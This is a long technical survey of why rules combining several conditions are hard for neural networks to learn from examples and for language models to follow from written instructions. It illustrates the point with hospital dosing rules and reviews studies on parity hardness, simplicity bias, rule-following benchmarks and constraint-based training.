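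Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, restate Kearns's 1998 theorem that no statistical query algorithm can learn all parities efficiently, and apply it to gradient descent. They also study what makes parities hard to learn during training, using tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs along the branches of a tree. They prove that, among solutions with the smallest possible weights, these models have no bad local minima, which are wrong settings of the weights that every small change makes worse. For a parity of *n* features, they find an extremely flat saddle point, a place where the error is level but still falls in some direction. A small move of size *ε* away from it lowers the error by at most roughly *ε*^(n/2). For 20 features and a move of 0.1, that is one part in ten billion.

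The statistical query bound has two gaps. It allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas the errors in real training are random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, not that any particular parity is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, closed both gaps for one kind of training. They used gradient descent, with random noise added at each step, to train networks with one hidden layer of standard neurons, which can express a parity of *s* features with *s* + 1 neurons. They proved that for any fixed parity that is large enough, the correlation between the network's output and the parity almost certainly stays below *e*^(−*s*/18) unless the number of steps is exponential in *s*.

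With 100 neurons, 2,000 features, noise of unit variance and 10,000 steps, "large enough" means a parity of at least 1,658 features. The theorem therefore explains why networks fail on very long parities, but it doesn't apply to rules with three or five conditions. Shoshani and Shamir also note that gradient descent can learn any parity if the network is artificially designed to imitate equation-solving, so no such theorem can cover every possible network.

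### Leaps and staircases

Correlations between a rule and single features matter at the start of training. Later progress depends on whether learning one part of the rule makes the next part easier to detect. Abbe and colleagues measure this with the "leap", which is defined using the products of features in the target's Fourier expansion. The leap is the largest number of new features that any product adds to those already covered, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

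Compare these two targets:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, \qquad h_2 = x_1x_2x_3$$

*h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same three features and have the same degree. The first term of *h*₁ has a correlation of 1 with *x*₁, so training finds *x*₁ first. A network that responds to *x*₁ can then detect *x*₁*x*₂, and after that *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Each term adds one feature, so *h*₁ has leap 1. Functions of this shape are called staircases. In *h*₂, all three features have to appear at once, so the leap is 3. With 100 features, training is estimated to take about 100 steps for *h*₁ and 10,000 for *h*₂.

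Conjunctions are easy by this measure. The expansion of AND includes every feature on its own, so its leap is 1 however many parts the rule has. But a refusal rule that requires both low kidney function and mismatched units has leap 2, because the two units appear in the expansion only as a pair.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network needs about *d*^max(leap − 1, 1) steps to learn all but a negligible set of targets. They proved a version of this for bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs, certain families of targets, and networks with two layers of weights, trained one layer at a time with some modifications. The conjecture remains open for yes/no features, but they proved a matching lower bound for methods that only measure correlations with the label. In a simulation with ordinary training and 100 yes/no features, a network learned a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 in four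 stages, with a plateau before each drop in error. The stages took roughly 10², 10⁶, 10⁶ and 10⁸ steps.

### When only ten records meet the condition

Rule B is hard to learn in practice because it has few examples, even though it has leap 1 and should be easy by the argument so far. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records, each of Rule B's three conditions holds in 10% of them, and the conditions are independent. All three then hold in 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 records. If Rule B is the only reason for refusal, the records look like this.

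| Conditions that hold | Records | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above 4 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Dose above 4 and low kidney function | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Unlike with parity, each condition is informative on its own, and so is each pair, but a model gains very little accuracy by learning from this. Approving every order is 99.9% accurate. Refusing every order that meets a single chosen condition would catch the 10 bad orders but also reject 990 good ones. Only a model that uses all three conditions does better than 99.9%, and only by a tenth of a percentage point.

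Ten is only an average, and about one data set in fifteen would contain five or fewer such records. The shortage affects testing even more. If the hospital sets aside 2,000 records for testing, about two will meet the condition, and by the formula in the first section, two orders without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 78%. Each further condition that holds in 10% of records divides the count by ten, so a rule with four conditions would apply to about one record in the whole data set.

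Conditions in real data are seldom independent. If frail patients tend to have both low kidney function and a second sedative, there will be more than ten records. But if doctors already know Rule B, they will rarely place an order that breaks it, so the records will contain hardly any examples of the orders it is meant to stop.

Cases where a threshold rule applies can be rare too, but a single condition reduces the number of relevant records only once, and records on either side of the cut-off help to locate it. If the pharmacist approved an order at 9 mg and refused one at 11 mg, both orders narrow the range in which the cut-off can lie.

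### Settling for an easier pattern

Rarity matters more because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. When a simple pattern explains most of the records, a network usually learns it first and may never learn the more complicated pattern that explains the rest. This is helpful in many settings, since the simple explanation is often right, but it does harm when the rule is about the exceptions.

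Paren (October 2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested this with parities, whose difficulty the experimenter can control. Each pattern is a parity of half the bits in a block of *d* bits, and the network must work out which half. Larger blocks make the pattern harder to find, since 16 bits have 12,870 possible halves and 22 bits have 705,432. The experimenter also sets the predictivity, which is the share of records in which the pattern agrees with the label. At a predictivity of 0.8, the pattern disagrees with the label in one record out of five.

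The experiments compared multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with transformers. An MLP passes its inputs through successive layers of neurons. A transformer, the design behind language models, processes its inputs as a sequence and learns which positions to combine. Paren ran over 50,000 trainings, with at least five per setting.

With one pattern, perfect labels and 10,000 training steps, the MLP and the transformer both reliably learned 16-bit blocks from 8,000 records. Those records covered an eighth of the possible inputs, so the networks had learned the rule and not just memorised the cases. With ten times as many records, the MLP learned blocks of up to 22 bits. The transformer did worse with more records, as its results on 18-bit blocks show (chance is 50%).

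| Training records | Training / test accuracy after 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, steps in proportion to records |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

The transformer memorised small data sets and learned nothing general. With many records and a fixed number of steps, it could not fit even the training data. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the transformer got perfect results with the largest data set in the table. More data therefore made the rule learnable but slowed learning, so a short training run could not show whether the extra data would eventually help.

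Lower predictivity hurt both kinds of network. The MLP tended to memorise misleading records, while the transformer handled these records better but did worse on large blocks, a sign of its stronger simplicity bias.

Another experiment in Paren comes closest to testing a rare or complicated rule against an easy habit. Paren built data sets with six patterns. Five were easy to find, with blocks of two to six bits, but agreed with the label only 60% of the time. The sixth was always right, and its block ranged from 2 to 14 bits. A majority vote of the five weak patterns is right about 68% of the time, so it offers an easy shortcut. With 8,000 records and 100,000 steps, both the MLP and the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly. Yet they largely failed to use the sixth pattern once its block reached 10 bits, or 14 bits when the weak patterns' blocks had only two. Training on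 fresh records at every step improved the MLP's results but often made the transformer's worse.

Paren notes that its transformer had about 35 times as many adjustable numbers as the MLP and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The networks were also small, and every input was equally likely. The slowdown was measured under a limited budget, so it doesn't show what a transformer could eventually learn. Paren did not test natural data, but predicts that similar effects are most likely with tables of records and limited computing budgets, conditions that the hospital would meet.

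Errors in the input features make combination rules even harder to learn, because they change the value of a parity far more often than that of a single-feature rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, generally failed to learn yes/no functions from inputs with such errors, while transformers learned some functions and failed on others. It attributes the transformers' failures to a bias toward functions of low sensitivity, which can lead them to learn a simpler function than the true one. It also warns that good results on parities of a few features give a misleading impression of how well transformers handle noisy inputs in general.

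### What makes combinations easier to learn

Intermediate steps help models most in learning combinations. Abbe and colleagues estimate that, with 100 features, learning a product of six of them takes about 10¹⁰ records. Adding a term for the product of the first three reduces this to about 10⁴, and a full staircase, in which each term adds one feature, needs only about 100. The hospital could provide similar steps by recording partial judgements as separate labels. If pharmacists noted "units differ" and "kidney function low" separately, a model could learn each part before combining them.

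In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested a parity rule on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The model saw 16 bits and had to write 16 pairs of bits. It could choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second had to be the parity of that bit, the next input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. Each step involves only three bits, but a random attempt gets all 16 steps right once in 65,536 tries. Training on 1,024 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct complete answers, taught the model only the output format.

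The alternative procedure first gave the model almost the whole correct answer and asked only for the end, then revealed less as the success rate rose. With this procedure, the same model learned the task in under 700 rounds of training. A similar method that did not adjust to the model's progress reached only 80% of the maximum reward after more than 16,000 rounds. The procedure needs correct partial solutions to reveal, and on mathematics problems it did not help models that had already been trained on most of the problem types.

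Even the order of the records can matter. Paren trained a transformer on a tenth of its 80,000 records for most of the run, then on all of them. The best of three schedules spent 90% of the steps on the small set, which is consistent with the finding that varied data slow the transformer down.

Uneven inputs also make combination rules easier to learn, and most real data are uneven. The exact cancellation behind the parity argument needs "yes" and "no" to be equally common. Suppose again that each unit setting is "micrograms" in only 10% of orders. The settings differ 90% of the time when the pump is set to micrograms and 10% of the time otherwise, so the pump setting alone strongly predicts whether they differ. With three features that are each "yes" 10% of the time, the number of "yes" values is odd 82% of the time when a given feature is "yes" and 18% of the time when it is "no". With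 five features, the figures are about 70% and 30%. Barak and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently under favourable input distributions.

Uneven inputs supply the missing signal, but they also make exceptions to a simpler, wrong rule rare. In the same case, the over-cautious rule of refusing whenever either setting is "micrograms" is right 99% of the time, as the previous section noted. The remaining 1%, about 100 records out of 10,000, are orders with micrograms on both sides, and a network with a strong simplicity bias may never learn to treat them differently.

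### What the hardness results rest on

Statements that a rule is "hard to learn" can rest on three quite different foundations, and events in 2026 weakened one of them.

Some results need no unproved assumption but apply only to a class of methods. Examples are the statistical query bound, the lower bounds of Abbe and colleagues for methods that measure correlations, and the theorem of Shoshani and Shamir about one kind of network and training. A cleverer algorithm can't make these results false, but they don't apply to algorithms outside the class, such as solving equations modulo 2.

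Other results assume that parities are hard to find when some labels are wrong. Wrong labels disrupt equation-solving because it combines many records. If 5% of labels are wrong, a combination of 50 records gives the right answer only about 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Gradient descent tolerates such errors much better, because they only reduce the correlation between the labels and the parity from 1 to 0.9. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that any method for finding a parity of *k* features out of *n* from noisy labels needs a number of steps that grows like *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this assumption.

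Nobody has proved that rules about combinations are harder to learn, and the boundary between easy and hard cases is still unclear. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, October 2026) reviews a related problem, where each record has exactly *k* features set to "yes" and the hidden parity may involve any of the *n* features. One fast method works if the error rate is below about 1/*n* and there are more than *n* records. Another works with about *n*^(*k*/2) records, provided the error rate falls as *n* grows. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 6, the second method would need about a million records. Bangachev extends the known easy cases somewhat, but a large region between them remains open. The usual techniques for predicting which problems are hard are unreliable here, because they classify as hard some cases that known algorithms solve.

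The third foundation was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes/no variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each, and it holds that every algorithm for this problem needs time that grows exponentially in *n*. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes how Koch, Strassle and Tan used a version of the hypothesis that also covers randomised algorithms. If this version is true, no algorithm can learn certain small rules, including decision trees and functions of a few features, under every distribution of inputs within a particular time limit slightly above polynomial.

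In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the hypothesis. Their running time is 2 to a power that grows slightly more slowly than *n*. They also refute the randomised version, because deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomised ones. The learning results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but this does not make the learning problems easy.

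Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show how to recover many results of this kind outside learning theory, with slightly smaller exponents. They replace the hypothesis with an older, weaker one from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. The method loses fine distinctions in running time, so the bounds for decision trees, which were only slightly above polynomial, may not carry over. The paper also discusses a proposal by Li, who considered the consequences for learning theory and suggested a range of intermediate hypotheses. The new algorithms already refute some of these, and others remain open.

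None of this affects the arguments about parity, correlation and rare records, which don't depend on the hypothesis. It also has no practical effect at present on training or checking a model. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for problems with a limited number of clauses per variable. For these problems, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the total number of variables and clauses is so large that it has more than a billion binary digits.

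## Do language models given written rules show the same pattern?

Anyone can give a language model a rule by writing it into the model's instructions, known as the prompt. The hospital could paste Rule C into a prompt, add the details of an order and ask for a verdict. The model would not have to discover from past orders that the two unit settings matter together, so it would no longer be a problem that gradient descent lacks the training signal it needs to find a parity. For each new order, the model would still have to find the rule, read the right facts and combine them correctly.

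Models have more difficulty executing a rule when the rule has more conditions, when its exceptions have exceptions, or when the prompt contains more rules. They handle some of these difficulties much better than others.

### More conditions in one rule

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave language models the text of a law or contract and the facts of a case as a list of labelled values, then asked for a yes/no decision. They put each case to a model three times and took the majority answer. One set of 43 cases concerned the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which an applicant can satisfy by any one of several routes. Each case listed up to 12 facts.

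Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got all 43 right. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, missed one, while the still cheaper GPT-5-nano got only 21 right and rejected 22 eligible applicants. By the formula in the first section, getting all 43 right is compatible with an error rate of up to 6.7%. A right verdict also doesn't prove that the model applied the rule to reach it. Still, the strongest models of spring 2026 made no errors here on a rule with several conditions.

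A second experiment suggests that combining conditions can be harder than reading them. Simpson and colleagues took nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. They compared models answering each question alone with a system in which Sonnet 4.6 only extracted the individual facts and a conventional program combined them. On the six tasks that involved classifying a single clause or question, the system scored within three percentage points of Sonnet alone. On two of the three tasks with multi-part rules, it did much better. For the American hearsay rule, it got 45 of 47 cases right, against 35 for Sonnet alone, 39 for Opus 4.7 and 40 for GPT-5.4. On the third multi-part task, about a court's jurisdiction, the system and Sonnet alone both got 24 of 25.

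Those gains may be overestimates. The researchers used legal guidance to write the program's rules, and for the three tasks with several parts, they split the cases into development and test sets only after writing the rules.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson and colleagues also wrote a mock law on spacecraft crews. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. Let *R* be 1 when someone has 500 hours and a licence, *S* when they are at least 60, *O* when the mission is orbital and *V* when they have 1,000 hours, with each equal to 0 otherwise. The person qualifies when

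$$2R + 2V + S - O > 0.5$$

The whole chain is therefore a halfspace. If we treat its four parts as independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be true or false, its average sensitivity is 1, the same as a single-feature rule. Each part also correlates with the answer, so a model could learn them one at a time from examples. By the measures in the previous sections, this is an easy rule.

Language models did worse on it than on the citizenship rules. The table shows how many of 68 cases each model got right under the same prompt in two successive months (a dash means the researchers did not run the model).

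| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 (100%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 (89.7%) | 67 (98.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (91.2%) | 60 (88.2%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 (75.0%) | – |

In March, Opus 4.6 misjudged seven people, all of whom were eligible but rejected. When the researchers ran each of these cases ten times, all 70 answers were wrong, so the errors were systematic. Models failed most often on a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. Both Claude models in the March test rejected this person every time, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as dependent on age.

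By April, most of these errors had disappeared, although the prompt and the model's name were the same and Anthropic had announced no new version. GPT-5.4 improved similarly on an insurance policy with five successive levels of exception. It got 56 of 58 cases right in March, and all 58 plus 16 new ones in April. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also got all 74 right.

The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 right and Opus 4.7 got 18. GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning, and all 20 when set to reason before answering. The other three configurations all wrongly approved the same claim. In that case, a builder had damaged sound work on a £200 million project to reach a defect, and the defect had caused no further damage. A later clause restores cover for such damage on large projects, but the claim fails at an earlier condition,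 so that clause never applies. One case is weak evidence that reasoning helps, and with only 20 cases the difference between 18 and 20 could be chance.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. When the researchers told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions, its accuracy on the spacecraft law fell from 90% to 65%. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but wrong approvals rose from none to 20, including one for a person with 499 flight hours. The new instructions seem to have made the model more likely to grant exemptions in general, without making it better at identifying when one applied. The researchers tested only one wording, and as of July 2026 they had not yet run the three other prompting methods they had planned to compare.

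Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which built the rule engine they compare the models against. The engine scores perfectly on their own cases by design, because the answer key comes from the formal rules that the engine runs. They also added some of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, so the error rates do not estimate how often a model would misjudge ordinary applicants. The results do show that a strong model can repeatedly fail the same nested exception while handling several parallel routes without error.

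### More rules at once

Most tests with many rules don't separate the number of rules from the difficulty of the task. For example, each added rule about an essay's length, punctuation or vocabulary makes an acceptable essay harder to write, even for a perfect rule-follower. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by using rules that in principle cannot interfere with one another. Each rule replaces one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a meaningless string of common nouns. A program can determine the right answer at every position, so each word that needs replacing is a separate trial.

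Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 2,958 such tasks with between 1 and 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. This produced 642,430 trials. He then fitted a model of the probability *π* of a correct replacement on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\eta = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The logit falls by 0.43 (plus or minus 0.10) each time the number of rules doubles, from 1 rule to 128, which multiplies the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. A model that is right 95% of the time would drop to about 92.5% after one doubling. A model that is right 99.9% of the time with one rule would be right about 98% of the time with 128, if nothing else changed.

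Other things do change in practice, and they cost GPT-4o mini more than the length of the list.

| Change in the task | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| Twice as many rules | 0.43 |
| Rule in places 65 to 128 of the list instead of first | 1.05 |
| Twice as long a text, for texts over about 270 words | up to 1.60 |
| Word twice as far into a long answer | up to 2.67 |
| Every word needs replacing, instead of very few | 9.35 |

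With eight rules and a text made of only eight different words, every word needed replacing, and the model got about half the replacements right. With the same eight rules and a longer text made of 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right. Accuracy depended far more on how often the model had to apply rules in quick succession than on how many rules it had.

Kutomanov uses the fitted model to derive an "instruction capacity" of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct replacements, or 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. These figures depend on the form of the fitted curves, because he adds up a penalty for each successive rule. The figures describe one small language model, now more than two years old, on an artificial task.

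A 95% success rate per replacement is also much weaker than following every rule. If a model had a 95% chance of following each of 38 rules, and its errors were independent, it would follow all 38 in only 14% of answers. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues that found the same effect with ordinary writing instructions. GPT-4o followed a given instruction 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when there were ten, but it followed all ten in only 21% of answers. If errors were independent, an 85% success rate on each of ten instructions would give 20%, so most of the drop comes from multiplying the individual rates.

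Stronger models also failed at larger counts. Kutomanov describes a test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. The 20 included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. Both were almost perfect up to some number of words and then declined quickly, whereas GPT-4.1 declined steadily.

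### Finding the rules and linking them

In real use, a model must often work out which rules apply, and it may need the conclusion from one rule to apply the next. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *RuleWeaver*. They extracted simple if-then rules from policy reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and made each more complicated over five rounds that could add conditions, exceptions, conflicts or priorities. They then had a model write 96 scenarios, each depending on five rules hidden in a pool of 200.

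The 11 models tested, with reasoning switched off or set low, did badly, and none averaged more than about 54 out of 100 from an automatic grader. The average score was 68.1 when the longest chain of dependent steps had two steps, 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four. Models were least accurate on rules whose complications included an exception, applying them correctly 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules with a conflict.

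Yu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types, and an answer could contain several. They looked separately at the 291 answers that cited all five relevant rules.

| Error | All 1,056 answers | Answers that cited every relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a relevant rule | 72.2% | – |
| Misapplied a rule it cited | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Mishandled an exception or conflict | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Lost an intermediate step or dependency | 86.7% | 74.9% |
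| Reached an inconsistent final answer | 64.2% | 66.3% |

The right-hand column shows that most of the answers that found all the rules still missed an intermediate step, and two-thirds reached the wrong final answer. The test with smaller pools gave a similar result. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the weaker models, scored 40.5 when it received only the five relevant rules and 25.4 when 195 irrelevant ones were added. Most of the points it missed were therefore not due to the irrelevant rules.

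The grading is strict because it awards points for stated intermediate conclusions as well as for the outcome, so a model that reasoned correctly without writing down its steps would lose the points for those steps. The automatic grader's scores correlated well with human scores, at roughly 0.76 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. However, the models ran with reasoning mostly off, so the study measures something close to their first answers and gives only a rough idea of what they could do with time to reason.

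An older test, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), shows that reasoning does not remove every limit. Models receive a grammar, a list of rules for replacing one symbol with others, and must decide whether it can produce a given string. Each rule is trivial, but checking a string may require trying very many combinations. The standard method takes time proportional to *G* × ℓ³, where *G* is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so doubling the length can multiply the work by eight. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. On the larger grammars, which had up to 500 rules, every model fell to near chance, including o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

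These reasoning models wrote less as the problems became harder. Petty and colleagues found that models switched from following a valid procedure to guessing from superficial features. They ran their tests in April and May 2025, and later models may well do better, but reading the rules better would not reduce the number of combinations to check.

### When the model writes a program

A model can write a program to apply a rule instead of applying the rule itself, and the program will combine the conditions in the same way every time. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for ten building rules modelled on real codes of practice. Some need only measurements of one object, such as whether a parking bay is at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. Others depend on relations between objects, such as whether every room has a permitted escape route to a staircase.

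The researchers compared six ways of organising the work. In the simplest, a model wrote a program from the rule alone. In ARCHER, one copy of the model planned the program, another wrote it, and a third ran it on a building that experts had already labelled and reported the errors. This process ran for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then ran the program on a second, unseen building. The score was the share of relevant objects on which the program agreed with the experts, with overlooked objects counted as disagreements.

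Averaged over all six methods and four models, the parking rule scored 0.80 and a rule about tracing sewer connections scored 0.49, so simple limits again ranked above relations. ARCHER narrowed the gap but did not reverse the ranking. It raised the score on the escape-route rule from 0.35 with the simplest method to 0.83, and the score on a rule about the clearance between parking bays and other objects from 0.39 to 0.92. GPT-5.5 with ARCHER scored 1.00 on escape routes, slightly above its 0.96 on parking bays.

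Some of the difficulty showed up in the cost of producing the checkers. With GPT-5.5, a checker for motorcycle bays cost $0.57 in computation, while one that measures the clear width of staircases cost $24.35. GPT-OSS-120B, a compressed open model run on a single desktop machine, matched GPT-5.5 on parking bays but scored 0.04 on sewer connections, so the method could not make up for a weak model.

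The results cover only ten rules, each with one building for development and one for testing. The reported scores are for the best-scoring version of each program, which may overstate how well all the methods perform. Experts also had to rewrite each rule as an unambiguous flow chart before the work began. Relational building rules are harder partly because of geometry. For instance, a bay on a slope looks too short on a flat plan. The gap therefore reflects more than logical complexity.

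### Learning theory, retrieval and working memory

Learning theory predicts a rule's difficulty from its shape, but its predictions often fail for written rules. The spacecraft law is a halfspace with an average sensitivity of 1, yet models that had no trouble with several parallel routes made stable errors on it. The theory also doesn't explain why a rule becomes harder to follow when unrelated rules share the prompt, as happened with Kutomanov's rules. None of these studies compared a written XOR with a written AND of the same size, so they don't show whether Rule C is harder than Rule B once the hospital has stated both.

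For long lists of rules, failed retrieval is a better explanation. A model may be able to apply a rule but still fail to use it when it applies. The best evidence is that repeating the rules helps, although it adds no information. Kutomanov describes a study by Epstein and colleagues in which instructions were scattered over many turns of long conversations. When all the instructions were repeated at the end, the share that models followed rose by an average of 22 percentage points. In a study by Mittal, which Kutomanov also reviews, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Models' weaker compliance with rules late in Kutomanov's list also fits this explanation, since a rule's position doesn't change what it requires.

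Retrieval doesn't explain the wrong answers in RuleWeaver that cited every relevant rule. Those errors look more like a limit on working memory, the amount of intermediate information that a system can keep and update while it works. A chain of four dependent steps requires the model to carry three interim conclusions forward, and a model that answers without reasoning has nowhere to write them down. This would explain why deeper chains hurt performance so much in a test with reasoning mostly off, and why GPT-5.4 solved the awkward insurance case once it reasoned first. However, none of the researchers isolated the cause, and Kutomanov says that his measurements establish the form of each loss but not its mechanism. In RELIC, the amount of computation alone is a sufficient explanation.

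Learning theory may still matter indirectly, because a language model learned to follow rules in training. Exemptions for age are a familiar pattern, and treating a veteran's exemption as an age exemption gives the right answer for anyone over 60 with 1,000 hours. That resembles the simplicity bias described in the previous section. Simpson and colleagues did not test this conjecture, but it would explain why their added instructions shifted the errors from rejections to approvals without removing them.

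The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Opus 4.7 already got every case right on the original spacecraft and insurance sets, so the failures seen on those sets are probably out of date. The problems with long lists and long chains are more likely to persist, at higher thresholds, because they appeared across many models and grew with length. For the hospital, the change in Opus 4.6 between March and April matters as much as any single score. A model it uses through another company's service can gain or lose the ability to follow a rule while keeping the same name, so a test of that rule is evidence only about the model on the day of the test.

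## Can a rule be imposed on a model instead of learned from examples?

Because the hospital already knows Rules A and B, it can impose them instead of relying on a model to infer them from past orders or apply them correctly from a prompt. It can penalise violations during training, build the rules into the network, search for violations and correct them, or check the model's output before it reaches the pump.

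All these methods lower measured accuracy when the labels break the rule. The data contradiction rate, *c*, is the share of records meeting a rule's condition whose label breaks the rule. If the condition holds in a share *q* of records, a model that always obeys will disagree with the labels in *q* × *c* of all records. *SaDe*, by Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, gives an example with a rule of the same form as Rule B. The rule denies a loan to anyone with no credit history and an income below $5,000, and 30 of the 614 records break it. A model that always obeys can therefore match at most 95.1% of the recorded decisions. Rule B covers only 10 of the hospital's 10,000 orders, so obeying it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if pharmacists approved all ten. That is a real loss only if the pharmacists were right.

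### Adding a penalty to training

Suppose the model gives each order a score *f*(*x*) and approves it when the score is above zero. The rule "if *P* then refuse" fails only when *P* holds and the score is positive, so training can add a charge for exactly that case:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{labels}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[P(x_i)]\,\max(0, f(x_i))$$

For Rule A, *P* is "dose above 10". For Rule B, it is the conjunction of the three conditions. The number *λ* sets how much a violation matters compared with an ordinary error. Only the score has to be differentiable, because *P* depends on the input, which training does not change. The penalty's gradient is

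$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[P(x_i) \text{ and } f(x_i) > 0]\;g_w(x_i)$$

where *g*_w is again the rate at which the score changes with the weight *w*. Each record that breaks the rule pushes its own score down, and the other records contribute nothing.

The penalty doesn't use labels, so the hospital can invent orders that meet Rule B's condition and add them to the sum. This makes up for having only ten real orders. Testing the condition takes one comparison per part, but covering the possible inputs takes a lot of computation because ten values for each of *n* features give 10ⁿ combinations.

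A low penalty does not guarantee that the model follows the rule, because the penalty, like accuracy, is averaged over all records. If the model approves all ten Rule B orders with a score of 1, the average penalty is only 0.001. The penalty also covers only the orders included in its calculation.

Contradictory labels add another problem. Suppose pharmacists approved 80% of a group of orders above 10 mg that the model cannot tell apart. If the score is the log-odds of approval, as in logistic regression, training without a penalty gives an approval probability of 0.8. A penalty with *λ* = 0.1 lowers this to 0.7, and the model still approves every order in the group. Any *λ* of 0.3 or more lowers the score to exactly zero, because the penalty vanishes there. The model then only just obeys Rule A, and a slight change in its weights could make it break the rule. One remedy is to penalise scores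 above, say, −1 instead of zero.

When a rule makes several demands, the penalties for breaking them must be combined. Researchers have proposed many ways to translate logic into penalties, called differentiable logics, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that it is unclear which suits training best. One of them, DL2, comes with a proof that the penalty is zero exactly when the network satisfies the rule. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), Capucci, Atkey and colleagues object that this proof is of little use because the penalty never reaches exactly zero in practice. The proof also doesn't explain why lowering the penalty should bring a network closer to obeying the rule.

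They replace yes/no satisfaction with a degree of satisfaction, and prove that in their logic

$$\text{degree of satisfaction} = e^{-\text{penalty}}$$

A penalty of 0.1 then corresponds to a degree of about 0.90, and a penalty of 0.01 to about 0.99. The theorem covers rules built from AND, OR and NOT, without quantifiers such as "for every order". It gives small penalties an exact meaning, but the hospital's decision is still yes or no, and the model can narrowly approve an order with a degree of 0.99.

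To measure how much this matters, Goyal and colleagues trained linear models with a penalty, then used a solver to search near each training record for inputs on which the model broke the rule. Each feature was scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the solver could change it by at most 0.01 or 0.1.

| Rule | Records that break it | Records with a violation within 0.01 | Records with a violation within 0.1 |
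|---|---|---|---|
| A Beatles song is pop or rock | 60 of 793 | 0.7% | 8.9% |
| Deny loans to low earners with no credit history | 30 of 614 | 0% | 0% |
| Spending stays below income, and going out below 5% of it | 862 of 1,000 | 5.6% | 77.5% |

The loan rule, which most resembles Rule B, had no violations. Goyal and colleagues say that nobody knows under which conditions this happens. After penalty training, engineers therefore often try to prove that the network obeys the rule. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) uses the same formula for both the training and the proof.

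### Building the rule into the network

A network can also end in a layer that turns any forbidden output into a permitted one. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, do this by projection, which means moving the output as little as possible. Suppose the network gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3 for an order of 12 mg, and Rule A permits only "refuse". The layer picks the permitted option with the highest probability, here "refuse", and collects the set *A* of other options that are at least as probable, give or take a tiny gap *ε*. It then sets

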